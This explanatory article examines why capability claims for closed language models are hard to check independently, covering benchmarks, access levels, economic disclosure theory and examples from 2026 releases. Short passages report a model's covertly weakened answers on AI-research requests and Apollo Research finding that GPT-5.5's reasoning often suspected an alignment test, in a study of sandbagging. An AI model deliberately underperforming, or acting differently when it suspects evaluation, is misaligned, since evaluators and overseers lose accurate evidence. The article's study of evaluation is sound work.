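# Inflated expectations of language models whose capabilities cannot be independently validated

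## What a capability claim is, and what it takes to check one

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on very large amounts of text. Current models answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. The companies that build them say what each new model can do when they announce it, and customers, investors and governments act on what they say. A capability claim is a statement that a named system can do a kind of task at a stated level of success. It usually takes the form of a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

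In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. R&D World (2026) reprinted the figure from Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. This is a developer-reported score, meaning that the company that made the model also measured and published the result. Suppose that someone with the right skills and no ties to Anthropic wants to find out whether the score is correct.

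The stranger would first need the same model, and the name is not enough to identify it. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% in the same table, although it has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests. When one flagged a request during a task, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring. Small choices in the harness can change scores a lot. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining a widely used harness, compares several models on the same science questions in two common prompt styles. Changing the style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4%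 but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%.

The stranger also needs the questions. If they are public, they may be in the model's training data, or the model may be able to look them up during the test. Either kind of contamination can turn a test of ability into a test of memory. Keeping the questions private can prevent a test from being run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

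Checking a capability claim also takes money and time. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that one current model produced 275 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on the company's index of about ten tests. At the list price of $40 per million, that output costs about $11,000, before any charge for input. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most models.

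Last, an outside evaluator needs permission to publish. Independent validation, in the strict sense, is a check by a party that the developer neither owns nor controls and that may publish its results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic then had the opportunity to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Anthropic neither owns nor controls METR, but its opportunity to edit the summary leaves some doubt about whether METR was free to publish its results. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the summary, so readers can at least take it into account.

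### Levels of access

How many of these things an outsider can get depends mostly on how the developer releases the model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| No access | Whether the published figures are consistent, and any finished output that the developer releases |
| Restricted release | Chosen partners can run tests; everyone else can only read what the partners publish |
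| Chat page | Whether the product can do a particular task on a particular day |
| Programming interface | Success rates over thousands of tasks, with the outsider's own harness |
| Interface with output probabilities | How much probability the model gives to an answer, including answers it did not write |
| Downloadable weights | Scores on a version that stays fixed, and the model's internal workings |
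| Weights with training data | Whether the test questions, or close relatives of them, were in the training data |

In the first five rows the model is closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Some of the strongest systems currently have a restricted release, in which only partners chosen by the developer get access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

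The order in the table is rough, because a partner under restricted release may see more than a paying customer does, such as a version without refusals or the model's raw reasoning. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that evaluators had rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even a model's written reasoning. Access to written reasoning has since changed in at least one case. By September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible.

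A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but a chat page shows only the resulting text. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the example of a camper who has no pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher wants to compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. Seeing only the most probable word reveals little about that understanding. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either, because its answer may not match the probabilities it computes. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models generally unsuited to research on how models perform. They know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that has offered probabilities for words the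 user chooses.

The last row matters because the weights alone don't show what a model was trained on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that an evaluator has to look at the training data to tell general reasoning from extrapolation of similar training examples. A few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with their training data.

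### Four kinds of check

Repeating the developer's test is the most direct check and the most demanding, because it requires everything on the stranger's list. If the result differs, the stranger has to work out which item was different before concluding that the developer was wrong.

Anyone who can use a model can run a new test on it. A new test cannot confirm the developer's number, but it gives evidence about the ability that number is meant to measure, and it allows comparisons that developers' own reports do not. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models on the same tests. Before that, the average model had results on only 17.9% of their core tests, and the original papers for two major models shared no datasets.

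Some outputs can be judged without access to the model. Anthropic's announcement says that its 5.2 models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof-checking program can verify a formal proof line by line, so anyone who has the files can confirm it. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose, and for existence proofs, where one success is enough to show that a system can do something. The files cannot confirm the 30 hours, the amount of human help or the number of failed attempts. A single verified success also doesn't establish a success rate, which buyers usually want to know.

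The remaining kind of check is an audit of the developer's records. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, together with what METR already knew of earlier models. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Audits vary in depth. Charnock and colleagues put yes-or-no assurances at the shallow end, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full evaluation reports and transcripts are at the deep end, and they let an auditor see whether a poor result reflects the model or a badly run test. An embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that works inside the developer, may learn even more.

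A benchmark score is usually the share of test answers that a scoring rule accepts, so a claimed score of 90% means that the rule accepts 90% of the model's answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for checking such claims in which the model's owner performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only on the order of 1/g, where g is roughly the precision wanted. For a precision of one percentage point, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor. This would mean much less work for the auditor where each evaluation needs a human expert. The auditor must still be able to run the model on those 100 items, and the guarantee covers one fixed model, so a developer that keeps changing its product would have to repeat the process.

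### Gaps in both directions

An expectation is inflated when someone believes a system performs better than careful measurement supports. If a buyer expects a system to get 90 jobs in 100 right and a careful test finds that it gets 70 right, the expectation is inflated by 20 percentage points. The test has to be careful because a poor one can show the same gap even when the buyer's expectation is correct.

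Poor measurements often underestimate what a model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and an outsider with a week and a generic prompt may not elicit much. Testing every model the same way can also underrate some of them. Liang and colleagues tried different ways of posing the same multiple-choice science questions. When they gave the models each answer option separately, and corrected for how likely the option was on its own, Meta's OPT scored 58.6% and an early Anthropic model 55.8%. When the models saw all the options together, OPT dropped to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%.

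Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI published for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The higher score describes what a customer gets with this fallback switched on, though part of it is due to Opus 4.8. The lower score fairly describes Fable 5 for a customer without the fallback, but it is far too low as an estimate of how much science the underlying model knows.

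### Three questions about one score

People who argue over a benchmark score are often arguing about different things. One may doubt that the number is accurate, another that the benchmark measures the ability it is named for, and a third that the ability carries over to real work. Each doubt could apply, for example, to a result in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that GPT-4, then the company's newest model, scored 92.0% on GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

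The score is accurate if someone who ran the same model on the same problems, with OpenAI's prompts, would again get about 92%. Some variation between runs is normal, but without an error margin the reader can't tell how much to expect. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

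An accurate score may still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability of interest. GSM-8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which it scores by whether the final answer matches exactly. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that GPT-4's training data included part of the benchmark's training set, which consists of practice problems separate from the test questions. This is not contamination, but a high score after training on similar problems supports a narrower conclusion than the same score without that training. Bean and colleagues give another example. Problems from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*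 (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and in the same paragraph described it as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios.

Better access helps with some of these doubts more than others. It can settle the first if there is a budget for the work. It helps with the second where the worry is about training data. It does little for the third, because even a fully open model has to be used in an actual workplace before anyone knows how useful it is there.

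### How models closed, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, outside testers often could not use a model at all. Liang and colleagues sorted models into open, limited-access and closed, and tested some closed ones, including a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. But they could not access five prominent models from Google and DeepMind (Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA, PaLM and U-PaLM), even though the companies had publicly described these models and reported scores for them. They expected PaLM and Gopher to be quite accurate but could not check. They also pointed to models that companies had never disclosed, some of which might already have been running inside products.

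The missing access also affected other developers' work. When researchers at Meta published the first Llama model in 2023, they wanted to compare it with PaLM and Chinchilla. Biderman and colleagues recount that the Meta researchers had to copy the scores from those models' technical reports because they could not rerun either model under Llama's test conditions.

Outsiders could put questions to GPT-4 soon after its report came out in March 2023, so in that respect it was easier to test than PaLM had been. But in the report, OpenAI withheld information about how it had made the model: the architecture and size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, and said that it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties.

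OpenAI checked for contamination itself. It found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally entered the training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. For the professional and academic exams, it also ran a version without the questions the model had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two scores. These were sensible precautions, but outsiders could not repeat the search without the training data.

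## Why claims that nobody can check may run high: the theory

Readers of the GPT-4 report had to take OpenAI's word that its search for contamination was thorough. For more than fifty years, economists have studied situations like this, where a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer does not, and the seller gains if the buyer thinks well of it. Their theories predict that, depending on what the buyer can check, trade may collapse, sellers may reveal everything, or sellers' statements may convey little information. The buyer is not fooled on average in any of these cases. Inflated expectations require something more, such as readers who believe what they are told.

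### When buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At a price of 0.75, more owners drop out and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody sells a car.

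Buyers in this market do not expect too much. The owners of good cars and the people who would have liked to buy them both lose. Akerlof counts this among the costs of dishonesty, because sellers of bad goods drive out honest business as well as cheating their own customers. A hospital that distrusts every vendor's accuracy figures may likewise turn down a system that would have worked.

The theory assumes that buyers can't check quality before they pay. That is mostly false for a system with a public chat page, which a buyer can try on a few real jobs for very little money, and closer to true for a system under restricted release. With either kind of access, the theory's account of why good sellers leave the market fits AI poorly. A car owner who gets a low offer can keep the car, but a developer can serve one more customer at little cost and so has less reason to withdraw a good system.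 Akerlof's point about incentives fits better. If buyers judge each seller by the group's average, most of the reward for better quality goes to the group, and a single seller has little reason to improve anything that buyers can't see.

### When sellers can prove quality

A seller who can prove quality avoids this problem. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be vague or say nothing but may not lie, and anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.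 This holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never come back.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal, but not misreport, several pieces of data about a product. Readers of AI announcements sometimes reason like Grossman's buyers. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Chan (2024) noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to announce Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Anthropic's best model on the other four.

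This reasoning is safe only if anyone can easily check the statements, and outsiders often can't check statements about a closed model. Grossman's example of an uncheckable statement is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. Claims that a system is "state of the art" have the same problem. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared pairs of models from up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards. It tested whether the model with the better average had a lead that was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, won more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most. In more than half of the pairs, the leading model failed at least one of these tests. On MMLU, a widely used test of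 knowledge in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are the most likely to attract state-of-the-art claims.

Milgrom's theory also depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the buyer knows how many facts there are, he can correct for this by assuming that the missing ones are no better than the worst one reported. Outsiders usually don't know how many benchmarks, prompts and versions a developer tried, so six good scores might be the only six or the best six of sixty. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify the number of facts, but doesn't explore it.

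Grossman warns that the result also fails when disclosure has drawbacks beyond revealing poor quality. Developers can point to such drawbacks, as OpenAI did when it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. If developers of excellent systems also keep quiet for such reasons, a reader cannot treat silence as a sign of poor performance.

### When sellers can only talk

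Economists call a seller's statement cheap talk when the seller cannot prove it and faces no penalty if it is false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such statements can still convey some information. The seller in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the report can be more informative when the seller and buyer want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem is correct.

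In a standard version of the theory, suppose a system's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the developer wants buyers to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between what buyers believe and what that side wants them to believe. The developer can then credibly tell buyers only whether the rate is above or below 30%. Buyers who hear "above" estimate 65%, the middle of that range, and buyers who hear "below" estimate 15%. A developer whose system is at exactly 30% wants buyers to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates. A developer with a better system prefers to say "above", and one with a worse system prefers to say "below", so buyers can believe either message.

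If the developer wants only 5 extra points, three ranges are possible: 0% to 13%, 13% to 47%, and 47% to 100%. If the developer wants 25 or more, buyers learn nothing. The top range is the widest in both examples, so the most favourable message is also the vaguest. In the extreme case, the developer wants the sale whatever the system's quality. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that no message is informative when the sender always wants the same action.

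Closed access makes developers' claims less like the verifiable claims in Grossman's apple example and more like cheap talk. Cheap-talk theory assumes that buyers know how far the developer's interests differ from theirs and correct for it, which is the assumption most likely to fail here. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, point out that the theory is hard to reconcile with evidence from finance, where analysts with conflicts of interest give overoptimistic recommendations and some investors believe them. Their model therefore includes credulous receivers, who take messages literally.

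In an invented example, a system can finish jobs that take a person up to 10 hours, and its developer wants the market to believe, on average, that the figure is 12. If half of the market is credulous, the developer announces 14 hours. The credulous half believes 14, the other half knows that the true figure is 10, and the average is 12. If only a fifth of the market is credulous, the developer announces 20 hours, because it must mislead a smaller group by more to move the average as far. In this theory, a more sceptical public therefore leads to larger exaggerations that deceive fewer people.

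Liars usually face some deterrent, such as penalties, the work of falsifying results or their own dislike of lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models such a deterrent and finds that almost every sender still exaggerates, even though receivers see through it. An honest sender would do worse, because receivers expect exaggeration and would mark down the honest figure too. Senders exaggerate less when the deterrent is stronger. On a scale with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the best senders bunch together at the highest claims and receivers can't tell them apart.

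### Picking the best of several honest results

Scores can also run high when nobody lies. Suppose a system would get 80% of a certain kind of question right in the long run, and a benchmark has 198 of them, as GPQA Diamond does. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically differs from its long-run value by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points.

The developer now tests five variants of the system, all equally good, and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of five scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the true score. With 20 variants, it is about 1.87 standard errors, or 5.3 points, above. The developer would then typically announce about 85% for a system whose true score is 80%. The same thing can happen when a company tests several private versions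 on a public leaderboard and publishes one.

Milgrom describes a similar effect, which economists call the winner's curse, in auctions for oil rights. Each bidder's estimate of the oil may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate tends to be too high.

The figures above are upper estimates because the variants all answer the same questions. If the 198 questions happen to be easy, every variant benefits, and picking the highest scorer gains nothing from that shared luck. If three quarters of the variance in scores is shared in this way, the expected excess halves, to about 1.7 points for five variants and 2.7 for 20. Averaging several runs of each variant reduces the excess further, since a system that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging can't remove the shared luck, but that luck is as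 likely to lower the published score as to raise it.

In practice the variants also differ in quality, so the best score reflects some real improvement as well as luck. Testing on new questions can separate the two. The choice of test method can also give one side an advantage, and repeated testing won't remove it. Chan gives an example from MMLU, where Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%. OpenAI announced 88.7% for GPT-4o, using prompts that let the model reason in steps. With the method OpenAI used for the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4.

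### How much an announcement should change a reader's mind

A reader who knows that announcements can mislead should still learn something from them. How much they should learn depends on how often developers announce success with systems that can't do the task. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 systems can do a certain task. Developers announce success for 95% of those (285 systems) and for 40% of the 700 that can't do it (280 systems). Of these 565 announcements, 285 are true, so an announcement raises the probability that a system can do the task from 30% to about 50%. An outsider then tests all 565 systems. Of those that can do the task, 95% pass (271), and of those that can't, 5% pass (14). The probability that a system that passed can do the task is therefore about 95%.

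| What the reader knows | Probability that the system can do the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The developer announced nothing | 3% |
| The developer announced success | 50% |
| Announced, and passed the independent test | 95% |
| Announced, and failed the independent test | 5% |
| Announced, and failed a test that detects the ability only 60% of the time | 30% |
| Announced, and passed a test that lets through half of the systems that can't do the task | 66% |

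If a reader treats the announcement as proof, their expectation is about 50 points too high. A reader who ignores announcements stays at 30%, which is 20 points too low.

The last two rows concern bad tests. Poor elicitation could explain the 60% detection rate, in which case a failure should lower the reader's estimate much less. The test in the last row might be contaminated in the same way as the developer's own test. An independent test adds the most information when its errors have different causes from those in the developer's test.

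### Promises that raise money

The economic theories concern existing products, but many statements about AI concern products that a company hopes to build, and not even the company can check those statements yet. Sociologists study the effects of such promises, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveys their field. A promise can attract money, staff and allies before anyone knows whether it is accurate.

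Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, consider expectations crucial to the momentum of many ventures in science and technology, especially before a product reaches the market, when it has yet to show practical value and investors must keep paying. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observes that new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often rely heavily on visionary claims, and that the early hype often far exceeds the results.

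Claims can run high even when everyone is honest. If several teams make sincere forecasts and investors fund the most ambitious, the funded forecasts will tend to be too high, for the same reason that winning bids for oil are. Unlike a bid, though, a forecast that looks inflated when a company makes it may help to make itself true by raising the money to build the system. So a company may later succeed even though its forecast was poorly founded at the time, or fail without having misrepresented what it had.

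### What holds claims down

Concern for reputation discourages exaggeration. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that sellers keep quality high for the sake of future profits, according to the summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989). Akerlof similarly argues that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Both mechanisms depend on customers finding out that quality is poor. A firm that uses a system every day will notice if it fails, but an investor who reads about an unreleased system may not learn the truth for years. A planned release therefore discourages exaggeration even before the system is out, because the developer knows that thousands of users will soon be able to try it.

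Rivals have a reason to test each other's products and publish bad results, but more scrutiny doesn't always help. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that when concealing or falsifying information is costly, senders may reveal more because others do. When providing proof is costly, each may reveal less because others reveal more, and a reader can end up worse off with more senders or better outside information.

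Liability raises the cost of a false claim. Fraud laws impose it on everyone, and regulators have used them against AI washing, meaning false or unsupported statements about a product's use of AI or its performance. A seller can also accept liability voluntarily. Grossman's example is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it. A client learns more from that fee than from a long account of past cases. A developer could charge only for jobs that its system completes, so customers would have less need to trust any benchmark. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't offer warranties more often.

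Developers have an incentive to understate a dangerous ability if evidence of it would oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people to plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages. Access to GPT-4 improved students' performance in three stages and experts' performance in all five, and by Chan's account the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which made the standard for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Statisticians commonly make this correction for separate hypotheses, so the choice may have been innocent, but Chan argues that OpenAI was testing only one hypothesis.

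### Predictions that data could refute

Taken together, these theories predict inflated claims under some conditions and accurate or understated ones under others. Several of the predictions are specific enough to fail:

- Developer-reported scores should exceed careful independent scores by more for closed models than for open-weight ones. Outsiders may elicit too little from both kinds, so a gap alone proves little. If the gap is equally large for both, closed access is probably not the cause.
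- Claims about systems that go on general sale soon afterwards should hold up better than claims about systems that stay restricted or never appear.
- If selection matters, the highest published scores should fall most on fresh questions, and more on short benchmarks than on long ones. Little or no fall would suggest that developers report typical results.
- For abilities that would trigger restrictions, independent testers should more often find a higher level than the developer reported.
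- Credulous readers should expect more than careful measurement supports. If surveys find that readers already discount developers' claims by about the right amount, then high claims exist without inflated expectations, and the harm is closer to the one Akerlof described, in which good systems go unsold.

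## How closed access stops or distorts outside tests

To check whether developers overstate what closed models can do, someone has to compare the developers' scores with careful outside tests. Closed access sometimes prevents such tests. More often, outsiders can run a test but get a score that is too low, too high, or for a different system from the one they meant to test.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

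In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted, to a small group of partners. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. The public could not check this even indirectly by testing Fable 5, because its filters blocked the same tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that 100% of the ProgramBench tasks went to a weaker model.

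Anthropic let some outside groups it chose test Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) describes work by METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

Access can also end suddenly. Within days of the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, about three weeks later, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In the meantime, nobody outside the company could start, finish or repeat a test.

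### Versions that change without notice

A score describes a model only until the model changes. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether a number is prime. Results differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

Some developers help outside testers by offering versions labeled by date. But a developer can still change the software around a model, the hardware or the numerical precision of the calculations, and outsiders rarely learn of it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that programmers complained early in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that made it worse. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider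 that lets users specify the exact version, keeps old versions available and gives assurances about both.

### Hidden prompts, routing and filters

Typing a question into a chat page tests more than the language model. The developer usually adds a hidden system prompt (instructions that come before the user's text) and may add web search, a memory of earlier conversations and filters on the answers. Michaelov and colleagues call the difficulty of telling which part produced a result the credit assignment problem. For example, an outsider who doesn't know that a system has a built-in calculator will credit the model when the system does well at arithmetic.

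These additions differ between one company's products. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai. An outsider who used the programming interface, where that prompt does not apply, could still find the problem and report it as a fault of Claude.

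A hidden filter is even worse for a tester. According to Goldman, a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but a test of whether a model can do AI research might consist almost entirely of such requests. The score would have been too low, and the tester could not have identified the weakened answers. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the filter visible. The revised system card says that these flagged requests go to an Opus model, as do requests flagged by the other filters.

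### Missing probabilities and missing reasoning

Closed interfaces rarely show the probability a model assigns to words the tester chooses, so a researcher who wants to test a closed model often has to use a different test. To check whether a model has learned English grammar, a researcher with open weights can compare the probability of a grammatical sentence with that of a nearly identical ungrammatical one. With a closed model, the researcher has to show it both sentences and ask which is correct. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this also tests skill at answering questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often large and heavily fine-tuned, so the substitute test may overrate them.

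Tests can also mislead outsiders who can't read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, against 0% of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the full evidence justifies.

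### Training data that outsiders cannot search

Anthropic describes Fable 5's training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Outsiders can't search that mix for benchmark questions, so they have to look for indirect signs that the model trained on them, such as a much bigger gain on a famous benchmark than on an obscure one that tests the same skill.

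In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. This was the highest score up to then, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reported that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games. In one Witness game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but his benchmark can't identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

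As with GPT-4's practice problems, training on similar puzzles would not be contamination, but the score would then be evidence of a narrower ability. A search of the training data would bring Ning and Kamradt much closer to agreement.

### Contract terms and cost

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of its test questions private, and its testing policy requires every model provider to agree to retain no data. Anthropic retains Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, so the foundation could not run verified tests in June. ARC Prize's *Results* now list Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's two older benchmarks, but give no score for it on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic presumably made an exception to its retention rule.

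Other contracts govern what a tester may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

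Cost can also limit outside tests. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 a run. In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 a run. All twelve runs exceeded the cap, and together they cost about $359,000. The foundation bases each score on a single run, so readers can't see how much the score varies by chance. It accepts free credits from developers and discloses them. Lack of time can also limit testing. The foundation tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort because it had so little time before the release.

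### Are closed models unfit for evaluation?

Michaelov and colleagues conclude from the changing versions, hidden components and missing information that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating how a model behaves, for comparing models, and for interpretability research, which tries to explain why models behave as they do. Evaluation and comparison would be possible in principle if providers fixed versions and separated the model from the software around it, but research on a model's internal workings would still be impossible. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise scientists not to choose a closed model over an open-weight one based on its reported performance alone.

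They make exceptions for one-off successes, solutions that anyone can verify, and research on how AI products affect people. Someone who studies whether a popular chatbot misleads its users has to study that chatbot. A single documented harm matters in such research, even if it is little evidence of how often the harm occurs.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, has evidence that supports a good reply. It finds that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, match those from independent runs, even though testers use different prompts and settings. Such agreement would be unlikely if hidden distortions were severe. Epoch AI also finds that an open-weight model's score can depend on which company hosts it. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers. On one, a faulty connection lost the setting for reasoning effort, so a model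 performed the same at all three levels. Many outsiders can't afford to run a large model on their own hardware, so their tests of open models also pass through software they don't control. Buyers usually want to know how well the whole product works, including its hidden components. Michaelov and colleagues accept evaluations of whole products, as long as the versions stay fixed.

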